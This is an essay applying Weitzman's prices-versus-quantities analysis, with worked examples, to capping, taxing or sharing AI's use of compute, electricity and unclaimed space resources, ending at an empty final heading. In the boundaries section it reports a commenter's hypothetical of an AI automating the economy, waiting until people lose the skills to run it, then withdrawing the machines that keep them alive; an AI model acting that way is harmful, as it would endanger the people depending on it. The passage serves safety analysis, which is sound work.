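# Capping or charging for AI resource use when its value is uncertain

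## The decision: a limit, a charge or a share

Artificial intelligence uses chips, electricity, water and land, and may later use robots, orbits and material from asteroids. A government, a group of states or the designer of an AI system may want to restrain this use, because use that benefits the user can harm everyone else. A *cap* limits how much of a resource someone may use. A *charge* requires payment for each unit but lets the user decide how much to use. A *share* gives other people a fixed fraction of the resource or of the income from it.

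Economists have compared caps with charges for half a century, often with pollution in mind. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the standard treatment, compares how well a cap (a "quantity") and a charge (a "price") work when the rule-maker is unsure what an activity is worth and how much harm it does. Anyone who writes such a rule for AI is also unsure of both, probably more so than the pollution regulators Weitzman had in mind.

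### The resources and the proposals

AI's use of computing capacity, or *compute*, is growing faster than its use of any other resource. The Bank of Canada's *Measuring the AI Economy* estimates that raw AI compute in the United States more than tripled each year in 2024 and 2025. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency projection that data centres will more than double their electricity consumption by 2030, to nearly 1,000 terawatt-hours a year.

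Some of the cost falls on people who took no part in the purchase, which economists call an externality. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of the utility AEP Ohio, which told residential customers to expect a $27 rise in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. Those customers had not agreed to the contract between the utility and the data centre.

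Legislators and researchers have proposed rules of all three kinds. Virginia's lawmakers approved a charge that Faivre and Cen believe is the first US tax tied directly to data-centre electricity use. Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, has called a tax on compute a sensible way to slow automation, according to the Cato Institute (2026), which rejects the reasoning behind such taxes. Bornstein and Bedi want a cap on the computation that companies spend on running AI models. In the kind of cap-and-trade system they describe, a public body sets the total and issues *permits*, each a right to use one unit, which companies may sell to one another. Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act comes closest to a share. It would impose a one-time tax on large AI firms, paid in company stock, and put the stock into a public fund.

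A limit, a charge and a share each need a unit to count. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a tax on arithmetic operations with a tax on tokens, the fragments of text that a language model produces. If a company halves the operations needed to produce a thousand tokens, it pays half as much tax on operations, even though those tokens displace as much human work as before. Under a token tax, it pays the same amount. A rule-maker worried about the power grid might reasonably prefer to tax operations, because fewer operations generally use less electricity.

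### What lies outside every boundary

Asteroid material and open orbits are *unowned resources*, meaning that no person or state has a recognised claim to them. The first taker therefore needs nobody's consent, whereas sellers of electricity and land can refuse.

*How to Make the Future Better*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, puts the energy available within the solar system at about a billion times the sunlight that falls on Earth. Forethought argues that a country or company that seized this energy early could turn a temporary technical lead into permanent superiority without military action.

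Even a well-behaved AI system may not limit its resource use out of respect for other people's rights. *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022), by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, is one of the more developed attempts to say what such respect involves. Critch defines a boundary as a layer that separates a living system from its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a firewall, a lasting separation between social groups, or a national border.

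*«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022) gives the formal version. Critch divides the complete state of the world into a living system's interior, its boundary, and the environment outside it. The system affects the world through the active part of the boundary and is affected by the world through the passive part. The boundary holds to the extent that no influence bypasses it. Critch measures the influence that bypasses the boundary on the way in with conditional mutual information, a quantity from information theory. It is zero when, for someone who already knows the present state of the interior and boundary, also knowing the environment would not help predict what the system will do next.

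A rule that keeps this leak near zero for every person, household and state would cover assault, burglary, hacking and invasion, but it would not limit how much of the environment anyone uses. An asteroid is part of every living thing's environment, and a machine can take it apart without crossing any skin, fence or border. Critch adds that a living system survives only while its surroundings stay hospitable enough, so a rule that also protected survival would forbid a machine to take so much sunlight that people froze. The boundary idea sets no limit on use that doesn't threaten survival.

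The same gap appears when the parties try to bargain. Theories of bargaining need a fallback, the outcome each side gets if talks fail. Critch proposes that boundaries provide it, since each party can withdraw and manage its own affairs. That works for things that already fall within someone's boundaries. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (Neyman, 2025) imagines a superhuman AI whose only task is to keep the peace. A reader's comment on the essay points out that present property rights and a ban on war would settle each country's fallback on Earth, but that it is hard to specify anything similar for unclaimed resources in space.

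Neyman answers that the peacekeeper must also block premature claims to space. Suppose that in 1700 England had signed a treaty giving Canada to the other major powers in exchange for all of the Milky Way except Earth. Neyman would call that treaty illegitimate today, because the powers of 1700 did not speak for people now alive and had no idea what they were giving up. Neyman admits to not having worked out how claims should open up over time.

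David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes as davidad, had described a similar "night watchman" in 2022, and saw that boundaries alone would not do. Dalrymple's watchman judges the world by its worst-off citizen on two counts: how badly others violate that citizen's boundaries, and how far the citizen falls short of "baseline access to natural resources". One way to write this is

U = min over all citizens i of min(−vᵢ, −sᵢ),

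where vᵢ is the violation and sᵢ the shortfall. The best possible score is zero, and the world reaches it as soon as nobody suffers a violation and everybody has the baseline.

This sets a minimum for what each person gets. It limits what anyone else takes only indirectly, to the total supply minus the baseline times the number of citizens. Where the supply is a billion times what reaches the Earth, a modest baseline leaves nearly all of it to whoever arrives first, and the score stays at zero. In the dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple also accepts the more general point. He agrees with a suggestion from Chris Lakin, who has collected much of the writing on boundaries, that safety would need separate specifications for things no boundary obviously contains, such as clean air and clean water.

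A reader commenting on Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) raised a harsher objection. The reader argued that an AI could, without crossing any boundary, automate the entire economy, wait until people had forgotten how to run it, and then stop maintaining the machines that keep them alive. Lakin replied that if the AI had promised support, withdrawing it would be a kind of theft. That may be right, but the protection then depends on an agreement about resources that somebody has to write.

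### Law or objective

Such a rule can be written into law, as a statute, a licence condition or a treaty that binds companies and states. Forethought lists several options: bans on owning or using certain types or quantities of space resources, a requirement for multilateral approval before anyone claims them, and agreements to build only a limited number of chips or power stations a year. Such laws rely on meters, inspectors and penalties, and they affect the AI system only through its owner.

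The rule can also be built into the AI system's own objective, the standard by which the system ranks its possible actions. A charge then becomes a penalty, a fixed number of points off a plan's score for each unit used, while a cap rules out any plan that exceeds it, however well the plan scores. Alignment researchers already work on related ideas. *Impact regularisation* penalises a system for the changes it makes to its surroundings, and *mild optimisation* aims at systems that do not push a task further than it needs. Both depend on the meaning of "enough" and "too much", which Critch (2022) tries to define in *«Boundaries», Part 3b*. "Enough" will usually mean enough to keep some living system going, such as enough food for a person, and "too much" will often mean a violated boundary, such as a park destroyed to make way for a road. The second test does not help with asteroids, where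 there are no such boundaries to violate, so the designer must supply a number.

### Thirty units, or forty a unit

Let q be the amount of some resource in use. *Marginal value* is what one more unit is worth to the user, after the user has paid whatever the unit costs to buy or extract. It falls as use grows, because a sensible user serves the best purposes first. *Marginal harm* is the loss that one more unit imposes on everyone else, and it often rises: the first data centre on a power grid may draw on spare capacity, and a later one may force the utility to build. Take these two lines, with invented numbers:

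marginal value = 100 − 2q

marginal harm = 10 + q

With no rule, the user carries on until another unit is worth nothing to them. That happens at q = 50, where 100 − 2q = 0, and the last unit does 60 of harm for no gain. The best amount is q = 30, where marginal value (100 − 2q) and marginal harm (10 + q) are both 40. Another unit benefits the user more than it harms others only when use is below 30.

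A rule-maker who knows both lines can use either a cap or a charge to hold use at 30 units. Under a cap of 30, the user would like more but stops at the limit. Under a charge of 40 per unit, the user stops when another unit is no longer worth the payment, which happens when 100 − 2q = 40, or q = 30.

Adding up the units gives a total value of 100q − q² and a total harm of 10q + q²/2.

| Amount used | Total value | Total harm | Net benefit | Loss against the best |
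|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a ban) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,350 |
| 20 | 1,600 | 400 | 1,200 | 150 |
| 30 (cap of 30, or charge of 40) | 2,100 | 750 | 1,350 | 0 |
| 40 | 2,400 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 150 |
| 50 (no rule) | 2,500 | 1,750 | 750 | 600 |

The last column follows the formula 1.5 × (q − 30)², so a small miss causes a small loss, and doubling the miss quadruples the loss. In this example, a complete ban is worse than no rule because it prevents the early units, which are worth far more than the harm they do. With a steeper harm line, that ranking would reverse.

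Weitzman states the general result for a good that people want more of, such as clean air, which has a cost to produce and a benefit to those who have it. For AI, the equivalent good is *not using* the resource. If the user has given up a units, starting from 50, giving up one more costs the user 2a and spares everyone else 60 − a. These are equal at a = 20, which leaves 30 units in use, and both again come to 40. Weitzman's marginal cost is therefore the marginal value the user loses, and his marginal benefit is the harm avoided. Under complete knowledge, Weitzman finds "a formal identity between the use of prices and quantities".

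The equivalence between a cap and a charge depends on the lines having the usual shapes. Weitzman notes that if they don't, there may be no price that leads users to the desired amount. The equivalence also applies only to how much gets used, which is a separate matter from who should have the money. A charge of 40 per unit on 30 units collects 1,200 from the user, while a cap with free permits collects nothing. A share addresses the question of who should have that money most directly.

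Weitzman argues that setting a charge takes no less information than setting a cap, contrary to what people often claim. The example supports him, because the rule-maker has to know where the lines cross to set either figure, 30 or 40.

The equivalence between a limit and a charge in an AI system's objective is called Lagrangian duality. A system that maximises its value subject to q ≤ 30 behaves like one that maximises its value minus 40 for each unit used. Critch thinks it is a mistake to use this duality to combine a system's goal and the scope of its work in one formula. An electrician's scope of work limits how the job gets done and even what the electrician should think about, as well as how the house ends up. The penalty of 40 also depends on the system's value line, so if a more capable system finds better uses for the resource, the same penalty will no longer keep its use to 30.

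In practice, the regulator doesn't know where the two lines are. Weitzman describes the problem as mainly "an information gap". Even the engineers closest to production cannot say beforehand what it will cost, and the central planner knows less than they do. Once regulators set a rule, they have to live with it at least until they can revise it. Kang (2026) reworks the problem in *Prices vs. Quantities* and objects that Weitzman's method still requires the regulator to know a great deal, since it takes the likely size of the errors as given.

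Suppose the rule-maker has drawn the lines wrongly, and marginal value is really 120 − 2q. The cap still holds use at 30, so the user goes without units worth up to 60 each. Under the charge, use rises until marginal value falls to 40, which happens at 40 units. Neither rule now gives the best result, so Weitzman asks "which one comes closer under what circumstances". His answer depends on how steep the two lines are.

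## Calculating which instrument loses less

If marginal value is 120 − 2q, the best amount is 36⅔ units, where marginal value equals marginal cost. The cap of 30 leaves use 6⅔ units too low, and the charge of 40 leaves it 3⅓ units too high. The loss is 1.5 times the square of the difference between actual and best use, or about 67 under the cap and 17 under the charge. The charge loses less here, but with other slopes it would lose more than the cap.

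### An error of ten in either direction

Suppose the rule-maker expects marginal value to be 100 − 2q, but it is equally likely to be 110 − 2q or 90 − 2q. The user knows which it is, but the rule-maker has to act before finding out and can do no better than the original cap of 30 or the original charge of 40.

| True marginal value | Best amount | Use under the cap | Use under the charge | Loss under the cap | Loss under the charge |
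|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 − 2q | 33.3 | 30 | 35 | 16.7 | 4.2 |
| 90 − 2q | 26.7 | 30 | 25 | 16.7 | 4.2 |

Use doesn't respond to the news at all under the cap, but it responds too much under the charge. A user facing the higher line expands to 35 units because the charge is still 40 per unit, although the harm done by the last unit has risen to 45. Karp (2025), in *The role of information and market concentration in regulation*, notes that use always varies more than would be best for society when users take a fixed charge as given.

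Averaged over both cases, net benefit is 1,350 under the cap and 1,362.5 under the charge. Weitzman defines Δ as the expected net benefit under the best charge minus that under the best cap. Here Δ is 12.5, and a positive Δ favours the charge.

### Weitzman's formula

In Weitzman's derivation, the good is again the resource left unused. Let a be the number of units the user gives up and â the number the rule-maker aims for. C′ and B′ are the expected marginal cost and marginal benefit of giving up units, measured at â. C″ is the rate at which marginal cost rises, and B″ is the rate at which marginal benefit changes. B″ is negative because each further unit given up spares other people less harm than the one before.

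Near the target, Weitzman treats both lines as straight:

marginal cost = C′ + e + C″(a − â)

marginal benefit = B′ + B″(a − â)

The error e is the amount by which the rule-maker misjudges marginal cost. It averages zero, and its variance (the average of its square) is σ².

The best cap makes the user give up exactly â units, where expected marginal cost equals expected marginal benefit, so C′ = B′. Under a charge, the user gives up units until giving up one more would cost as much as paying for it. If the charge is C′, that happens when

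C′ + e + C″(a − â) = C′, so a = â − e/C″.

The user therefore gives up less than planned when the loss from doing so is larger than expected, and more when it is smaller. Weitzman shows that C′ is also the best charge, because with straight lines the errors in either direction balance out.

Moving from â to â − e/C″ changes the two totals as follows:

change in cost = −C′e/C″ − e²/(2C″)

change in benefit = −B′e/C″ + B″e²/(2C″²)

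The terms in e average zero, and e² averages σ². Subtracting the change in cost from the change in benefit gives Weitzman's result:

Δ ≈ σ²B″/(2C″²) + σ²/(2C″)

To apply this to resource use, let marginal value fall at rate v and marginal harm rise at rate h as use grows. Each further unit given up costs the user v more than the last and spares everyone else h less, so C″ = v and B″ = −h. An error of ten in the value of a unit is also an error of ten in the cost of giving it up, so σ² stays the same. Substituting gives

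Δ = σ²(v − h)/(2v²).

Environmental economists routinely make this translation. Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, count the profit a firm forgoes by producing less as part of its cost of control. Hoel and Karp (2001), in *Taxes versus Quotas for a Stock Pollutant*, treat the cost a firm avoids by not cutting pollution as its benefit from emitting.

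With v = 2, h = 1 and σ² = 100, the formula gives 100 × 1/8 = 12.5, as in the table. It also helps to write Δ as a gain minus a loss:

Δ = σ²/(2v) − hσ²/(2v²)

The gain, σ²/(2v), comes from letting the user take more when the resource is worth more and less when it is worth less. In the example, average total value rises by 25, from 2,100 under the cap to 2,125 under the charge. The loss, hσ²/(2v²), comes from each extra unit of use adding more harm than the one before. Going from 30 units to 35 adds more harm than going from 30 to 25 removes, so average harm rises from 750 under the cap to 762.5 under the charge.

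### When harm rises steeply

Now take a resource with a flatter value line and a steeper harm line:

marginal value = 150 − q

marginal harm = 30 + 3q

These lines also cross at 30 units, where both equal 120, so a rule-maker who knew them exactly could use a cap of 30 or a charge of 120. The loss is now twice the square of the number of units by which use misses 30. The rule-maker again misjudges marginal value by ten in either direction.

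| True marginal value | Best amount | Use under the cap | Use under the charge | Loss under the cap | Loss under the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 − q | 32.5 | 30 | 40 | 12.5 | 112.5 |
| 140 − q | 27.5 | 30 | 20 | 12.5 | 112.5 |

The error is the same size as before, but the charge now loses nine times as much as the cap, and Δ = 100 × (1 − 3)/2 = −100. Letting the user respond still raises average value, by 50, but raises average harm by 150.

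In both examples, the loss under a charge is (h/v)² times the loss under a cap. If e is the error in marginal value, the best amount of use moves by e/(v + h), while actual use moves by e/v under a charge and not at all under a cap. The charge therefore misses the best amount by h/v times as much as the cap does, and the loss is proportional to the square of the miss. The ratio of the losses is ¼ in the original example and 9 in this one. The losses are equal when the two slopes are equal.

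Weitzman considers cases where one of the slopes is extreme. If harm per unit is constant (h = 0), the rule-maker can set the charge equal to that harm, and users will choose the right amount however badly the rule-maker has misjudged their value. If marginal value falls very steeply, as it would for a user with fixed equipment that can absorb only so much, use hardly changes under either rule and Δ is close to zero. A charge is dangerous when the value line is nearly flat. At v = 0.5, an error of ten in value moves use by 20 units, and at v = 0.1 by 100.

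Weitzman concludes that prices can be "a disastrous choice of instrument far more often than quantities can", and the translated formula supports this. For a given slope of harm, a charge's advantage over a cap, Δ, is greatest when v = 2h, where it equals σ²/(8h). The original example, with v = 2 and h = 1, is therefore the best case for a charge at that slope of harm and size of error, yet the advantage is only 12.5. A cap's advantage grows without limit as v approaches zero. Bourany (2023) goes further in a set of lecture slides, *Price vs Quantity*, and reports that quantity regulation is preferable in most cases. The formula doesn't support that, since a charge does better whenever v exceeds h, but it does show that wrongly choosing a charge can lose far more than wrongly choosing a cap.

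The comparison works even if the rule-maker picked the wrong target. Karp credits Newell and Pizer with observing that the same test applies to any cap and charge that lead to the same average use. If lobbying raises the cap in the original example to 40 units, the matching charge is 20, and its advantage over the cap is still 12.5, although both rules now permit too much use.

### Why uncertainty about harm drops out

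So far the rule-maker has known the harm line exactly. Suppose now that value is certain, at 100 − 2q, but marginal harm is equally likely to be 20 + q or q. The best amount is 26.7 units in the first case and 33.3 in the second. The cap sets use at 30 units. The charge of 40 leads to the same amount, because the user compares the payment with the value of a unit and has no reason to consider the harm. Both rules lose 16.7, so Δ is zero.

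When the rule-maker is wrong about both the value line and the harm line, and the errors are unrelated, the average losses from the two errors are added together. With errors of ten in each, the cap loses 33.3 on average and the charge 20.8. Both figures are 16.7 higher than when only value was uncertain, so the gap remains 12.5. *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (Weitzman 2018) confirms that such uncertainty about harm adds the same loss to every instrument. The result fails if use that is worth more than expected also tends to do more harm than expected.

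A cap protects people better than a charge when *additional* use would be much more harmful, which h already measures. Many people also think that a regulator who fears a large harm should choose a cap for safety. Kaplow and Shavell suspect that this belief is part of their profession's "folklore", and they reject it. A cap of 30 fixes the amount used but not the harm done by those 30 units, which in the example may be 300 higher or lower than the expected 750. The harm is just as uncertain under a charge when use stays at 30. A rule-maker who has no idea how harmful AI's use of some resource will be therefore needs a further reason to prefer a cap, such as a belief that the harm rises steeply with use.

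### What the user has to know

A charge improves on a cap only by letting the user act on something the rule-maker doesn't know. Kaplow and Shavell say it "harnesses" the firm's information. In Hoel and Karp's model, the firm learns its actual costs before deciding how to respond to the tax.

A rule-maker who asks users what the resource is worth to them may get distorted answers. Weitzman points out that producers have an incentive to mislead a planner who is still choosing a rule. Once a charge applies, users can't easily hide what a unit is worth to them, because the amount they choose to use reveals it. The rule-maker only has to measure that amount accurately.

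This advantage disappears if users know no more than the rule-maker. *Implications of nonlinearity in environmental instrument choice* (Paulson-Gjerde and Grossman, 2015) credits Jean-Jacques Laffont with distinguishing an information gap, where the firm knows something the regulator doesn't, from uncertainty, where nobody knows. Suppose neither side can tell whether marginal value is 110 − 2q or 90 − 2q until the resource has been used. A user facing a charge of 40 can act only on the average, 100 − 2q, and takes 30 units, the same as under the cap, so Δ is zero however large the uncertainty is.

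The variance in the formula should therefore include only what the user knows and the rule-maker doesn't. Suppose the error in the original example has two unrelated parts, one of ±8 that the user can see and one of ±6 that nobody can. The total variance is still 64 + 36 = 100, but only the 64 counts, so the advantage of charging falls from 12.5 to 64/8 = 8.

A charge also exposes everyone to the user's mistakes. If marginal value is 100 − 2q, but an overconfident user believes it is 110 − 2q, the user will pay for 35 units when 30 would be best, and the loss is 37.5. A cap of 30 would prevent it. This matters for AI because a company often must commit computing capacity to training a model before it knows how good the model will be. The company may still know far more than a regulator about its customers, its software and its other uses for the chips. The case for a charge is stronger for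 everyday running of models, where the company can observe demand, than for a large experimental training run.

### Many users and fixed quotas

With several users, a rule-maker can give each one a separate limit that it can't sell, or charge them all the same price. Weitzman compares these rules for n users who are alike except for the errors in their marginal values. Let ρ be the correlation between those errors: 1 if every user's value turns out higher or lower together, 0 if the errors are unrelated. In the notation used here, with v as the slope for the whole group, the result is

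Δₙ = σ²/(2v) − [hσ²/(2v²)] × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

The gain from flexibility, σ²/(2v), is the same as with one user, because each user still adjusts to its own circumstances. The extra harm depends on total use, where unrelated errors partly cancel as one company expands while another contracts. With many users and ρ near zero, a charge yields nearly all the gain from flexibility with little extra harm.

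In the steep-harm example, Δ is −100 with a single user. If users' errors are uncorrelated, Δ rises to −25 with two users, zero with three and +35 with ten. If the errors are perfectly correlated, Δ stays at −100 however many users there are. For correlations ρ between zero and one, a large number of users can make a charge the better choice in this example only if ρ is below ⅓.

Weitzman expects ρ to be close to 1 when producers are similar and use similar technology. That may describe the leading AI companies, which train similar models on similar chips. A new algorithm that makes computing more valuable to one of them will probably soon make it more valuable to the rest. Their errors will be less correlated when the uncertainty is about each company's own customers.

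Dividing use well among users doesn't guarantee a good total. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering each airline to supply a set number of aircraft is wasteful, because some airlines can spare them more cheaply than others. Offering a price for flights would draw them from the cheapest suppliers but might bring in too few, which would be a disaster.

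### How trading restores the efficient division

Tradable permits would fix total use and let a market divide it among users. The economist John Dales proposed such a market for pollution in 1968, and Weitzman notes in a footnote that it would, in theory, be even better than fixed individual quotas.

Suppose two companies share the cap of 30 from the original example. The rule-maker expects each to have a marginal value of 100 − 4q, where q is now that company's own use, and gives each one 15 permits. Together, two such companies would respond to a price exactly as the single user with 100 − 2q did. But company A's marginal value is actually 110 − 4q, and company B's is 90 − 4q. At 15 units each, another unit is worth 50 to A and only 30 to B. If they can trade, B will sell permits to A until another unit is worth the same to both, which happens when A has 17.5 permits and B has 12.5, at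 a permit price of 40. Total use is still 30, so harm hasn't changed, but the combined value has risen from 2,100 to 2,125.

A charge of 40 would have led the two companies to exactly the same amounts. Goulder and Parry (2008) explain in *Instrument Choice in Environmental Policy* that meeting a given pollution total at the lowest cost requires every source to have the same marginal cost. Chávez and Stranlund (2009) observe that a uniform tax equalizes marginal costs even when the regulator can't predict the total. Under tradable permits, the market price also equalizes them.

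If both companies' values had turned out ten higher, they would have had nothing to trade. The permit price would have risen to 50, and use would have stayed at 30, although 33.3 would have been best. Trading corrects how a cap is divided but doesn't change its size. Weitzman (2018) explains the general point that a single price lets the analyst treat all the firms as one big firm, with one cost curve and one error. The original formula then applies, with the group's error in place of a single user's.

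The steep-harm example shows how much difference this makes. The table assumes that the users' errors are unrelated and that the permit market is competitive.

| Number of users | Δ, charge against fixed quotas | Gain from making the quotas tradable | Δ, charge against tradable permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| 2 | −25 | 25 | −50 |
| 3 | 0 | 33.3 | −33.3 |
| 10 | 35 | 45 | −10 |

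With ten users, a charge loses 35 less than fixed quotas but 10 more than tradable permits, so someone who compared it only with fixed quotas would choose the wrong instrument. When permits are tradable, the number of users affects the size of the gap between the charge and the permits, but which one loses less again depends only on whether v is greater than h.

Proposals for capping AI's resources generally include trading. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a plan by Larsen and colleagues in which countries cap their total production of robots and compute and auction permits that can be freely traded. Bornstein and Bedi would also let companies save spare permits. They distinguish this from a credit programme, which measures each company against a baseline and sets no overall limit, so total use can keep growing. A credit programme allows trading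 but lacks the fixed total that makes a cap worthwhile when harm rises steeply with use.

Trading works less well when a unit of use does different amounts of harm in different places. Williams (2002), in *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, finds that fixed quotas can then be more efficient than tradable ones. For AI, a permit to use electricity might move from a region with spare power to one where the grid is close to failing, which would increase the harm without changing total use.

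Trading also needs enough traders. In Karp's model, large users ask for fewer permits than they want in order to hold the price down, which leaves some permits with companies that value them less. His equations imply that a market of three equal traders captures three quarters of the possible gain from trading, and a market of ten captures about 99 per cent. Only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, so a cap on those runs might create a market with closer to three traders than ten.

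### What the formula assumes

The formula treats both lines as straight in the range where use might end up. Weitzman justifies this by assuming that errors in marginal cost are small. The economist James Malcomson criticized such approximations in a 1978 note. Paulson-Gjerde and Grossman tried a model with curved lines and errors that multiply costs instead of adding to them, and found that most of Weitzman's insights still held. They also warn that when the uncertainty is large, a price might produce a net loss.

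The formula also assumes that an error moves the whole value line up or down without tilting it, and that the rule-maker knows both slopes and can assign probabilities to the possible errors. Hill (2024), in *Prices vs Quantities under Severe Uncertainty*, objects to the last assumption because he thinks present uncertainty about the climate is too severe for it. This objection applies at least as strongly to AI, where nobody has decades of measurements to draw on.

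The formula also assumes that the cap always binds, meaning that users always want more than it allows. Karp notes that a lenient cap, set close to what users would have chosen anyway, often won't bind. Even the cap of 30 in the original example wouldn't bind if marginal value turned out to be only 50 − 2q, because the user would stop at 25 units. The loss would then be about 204, but the formula would give 417 because it assumes that use stays at 30.

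Finally, the formula assumes that the rule-maker sets a single limit or a single price and doesn't revise it. Weitzman accepts that an ideal rule would tell users what to do in every possible circumstance, but considers it too expensive to draw up and too hard to understand. Kaplow and Shavell reply that the tax rate could rise with use, as income tax rates do with income, and that the case for caps depends on ruling this out. On revision, Weitzman says that if planners could adjust a rule continually and users responded at once, other considerations should decide the choice. In the 2018 paper, he has in mind a rule that lasts perhaps five to ten years. At the growth rate that the Bank of Canada estimates for US AI compute, a value line drawn today could be badly out of date well before then.

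Weitzman suggests comparing Δ with practical considerations that the model leaves out, such as the cost of enforcement. Measuring every unit a company uses may cost a regulator much more than checking whether the company has stayed within a limit. In the original example, if the extra metering cost more than 12.5, the cap would be the better choice even though v is twice h.

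## Judging the slopes for compute, robots and unclaimed resources

By Weitzman's test, a charge is better than a cap if marginal value falls faster than marginal harm rises (v > h). Economists have begun to measure v for AI, but claims about h still rest mostly on argument.

### From elasticities to slopes

Economists usually report the response of demand to price as an elasticity, the percentage change in use when the price rises by 1 per cent. Let E be the size of the elasticity without its minus sign, P the full price of a unit including any charge, and q the amount used. If the price before the charge is constant, the value line has the slope

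v = P/(Eq).

Harm converts in the same way. Let t be the charge, which equals marginal harm at the target, and let k be the percentage by which marginal harm rises when use rises by 1 per cent. Then h = kt/q, and

h/v = k × E × (t/P).

A charge loses less than a cap when this product is below one. In the original example, the charge is the only payment, so P and t are both 40. At 30 units, E is ⅔ and k is ¾, so h/v is ½, as before.

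The table gives the value of k at which a cap and a charge do equally well. If marginal harm rises faster than that, the cap is better.

| Size of the elasticity, E | Charge is a fifth of the full price | Charge is half of the full price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| 1.1 | 4.5% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 1.7% | 0.7% |

When the charge is small, the harm from each extra unit must rise faster in percentage terms to justify a cap, because a small charge means the last unit does little harm, and even a large percentage increase in that harm is small.

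### How demand for computing responds to price

The elasticities of 0.78 and 1.1 come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy tokens from many AI models. Several companies may sell access to the same open model at different prices. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compared companies selling the same model on the same day, allowing for lasting differences between the companies, and found an elasticity of −1.11. A cruder comparison that ignored differences between models gave −0.55, because better models cost more and attract more use.

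Demand for AI as a whole probably responds less to price than this. A developer who leaves one host over its price can buy the same model from another, and total use hardly changes. OpenRouter's software makes some of these switches automatically. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect the whole market's elasticity to be substantially smaller, at least in the short run.

Lisk (2026) estimated demand for groups of models from each provider and found an average elasticity of −0.78. This figure depends on the assumed number of potential customers. When Lisk lowered the market-size multiplier from 2 to 1.5, the elasticity became −1.10.

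Fortune (2026) reported in September that cheaper tokens had not caused a surge in demand for the best models, according to Ara Khazarian, chief economist at the corporate-card company Ramp. This is consistent with demand responding weakly to price in the short run.

Over several years the response could be much larger, because companies need time to find uses for AI and build software around it. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reports that OpenRouter's traffic grew from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. It also estimates that the price of a given quality of output falls by about 70 per cent a year, which would cut the price to about a twenty-fifth over those 32 months. Attributing all the growth to cheaper output would give an elasticity of about −3.

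That figure is almost certainly too high, because OpenRouter also gained customers and the models became capable of more kinds of work. Zhang and colleagues add that OpenRouter's buyers are unusually sensitive to price. The data don't include large enterprises with negotiated contracts.

Users also differ in their sensitivity to price, which the average doesn't show. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) ranks independent developers building prototypes as highly sensitive, and self-driving vehicles, industrial robots and medical diagnosis as extremely insensitive. If AI spreads mainly into work that cannot stop when prices rise, the value line will become steeper, making a charge more attractive than a cap.

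All these figures describe tokens, but a rule might apply to computing operations instead. Computing is only part of the cost of a token, so a 10 per cent rise in the price of computing should raise token prices by less than 10 per cent. However, a company that pays for operations can switch to a smaller model or write more efficient software, so its use of computing could fall even if its customers bought as many tokens as before.

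### What more training is worth

A company buys training compute to make a better model, so the value of another unit depends on how much it improves the model and how much customers will pay for the improvement. Demirer and colleagues found that one extra point on an index of model intelligence was associated with a price about 3.9 per cent higher.

Suppose each doubling of training compute adds five points to the index, an invented figure. Each doubling would then raise the price of a token by about 21 per cent. If sales stayed the same, the value of one more unit of training compute would fall by about 40 per cent with each doubling, an elasticity of about −1.4. If a doubling added fewer points, the value line would be steeper.

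Comparing prices across models doesn't prove that training any one of them more would raise its price, and better models may also sell more. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) represents diminishing returns to quality with an adjustable parameter in its demand curve, so its result depends on the value the modeller chooses.

Returns also differ by use. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model loses half its share of programming use in about nine weeks as better models arrive, but its share of translation use doesn't decline. Programmers seem to value each improvement, while people who need translations are often content with the model they already use.

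A charge leaves the training decision to the company, so its effect depends on what training is worth to that company. Part of that value is revenue taken from rivals, which is no gain to society. Buyers also get benefits they don't pay for, which the company's revenue leaves out. Under the assumptions of Zhang and colleagues, the revenue taken from rivals is about three quarters of those unpaid benefits, so training would be worth somewhat more to society than to the company, before counting any harm.

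Much of the payoff also depends on what rivals release next. The company can't predict that any better than the rule-maker can, so this uncertainty doesn't strengthen the case for a charge.

### Flat value and fixed capacity

If the rule-maker misjudges the value of a resource by 10 per cent of its full price, use under a charge changes by about 10 × E per cent, where E is the size of the elasticity. An elasticity of −1 gives a 10 per cent change, which may be tolerable, but at −10 use roughly doubles or falls to zero.

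AI could make the value line this flat. A company can run as many copies of an AI worker as it has chips, so it doesn't have to hire less able workers as it expands. As long as there is plenty of similar work, the thousandth chip earns almost as much as the first. If the charge is slightly below what a chip earns, the company expands until it runs out of electricity, sites or customers, and if the charge is slightly above, it stops. The rule-maker would have to know the value of a chip almost exactly to set a charge that leads to moderate use.

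Over a few months, fixed capacity has the opposite effect. Suppose companies own 30 units of computing capacity and each unit is worth far more to them than 40. They will run all 30 under a cap of 30, a charge of 40 or a charge of 50. The charge takes money from the owners but leaves use unchanged, so Δ is zero. A steep but not vertical value line gives nearly the same result. With h = 1 and σ² = 100, Δ falls from 12.5 at v = 2 to about 2.4 at v = 20.

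Demirer and colleagues see a hint of such limits in their data, because providers seem to slow down when customers request more tokens. But a charge announced today also affects how many data centres companies plan to open in three years, and the value line will be flatter by then. A cap and a charge also differ if the rule-maker wants companies to leave existing chips idle, because the charge then has to exceed what some of those chips earn.

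### Whether harm jumps or grows smoothly

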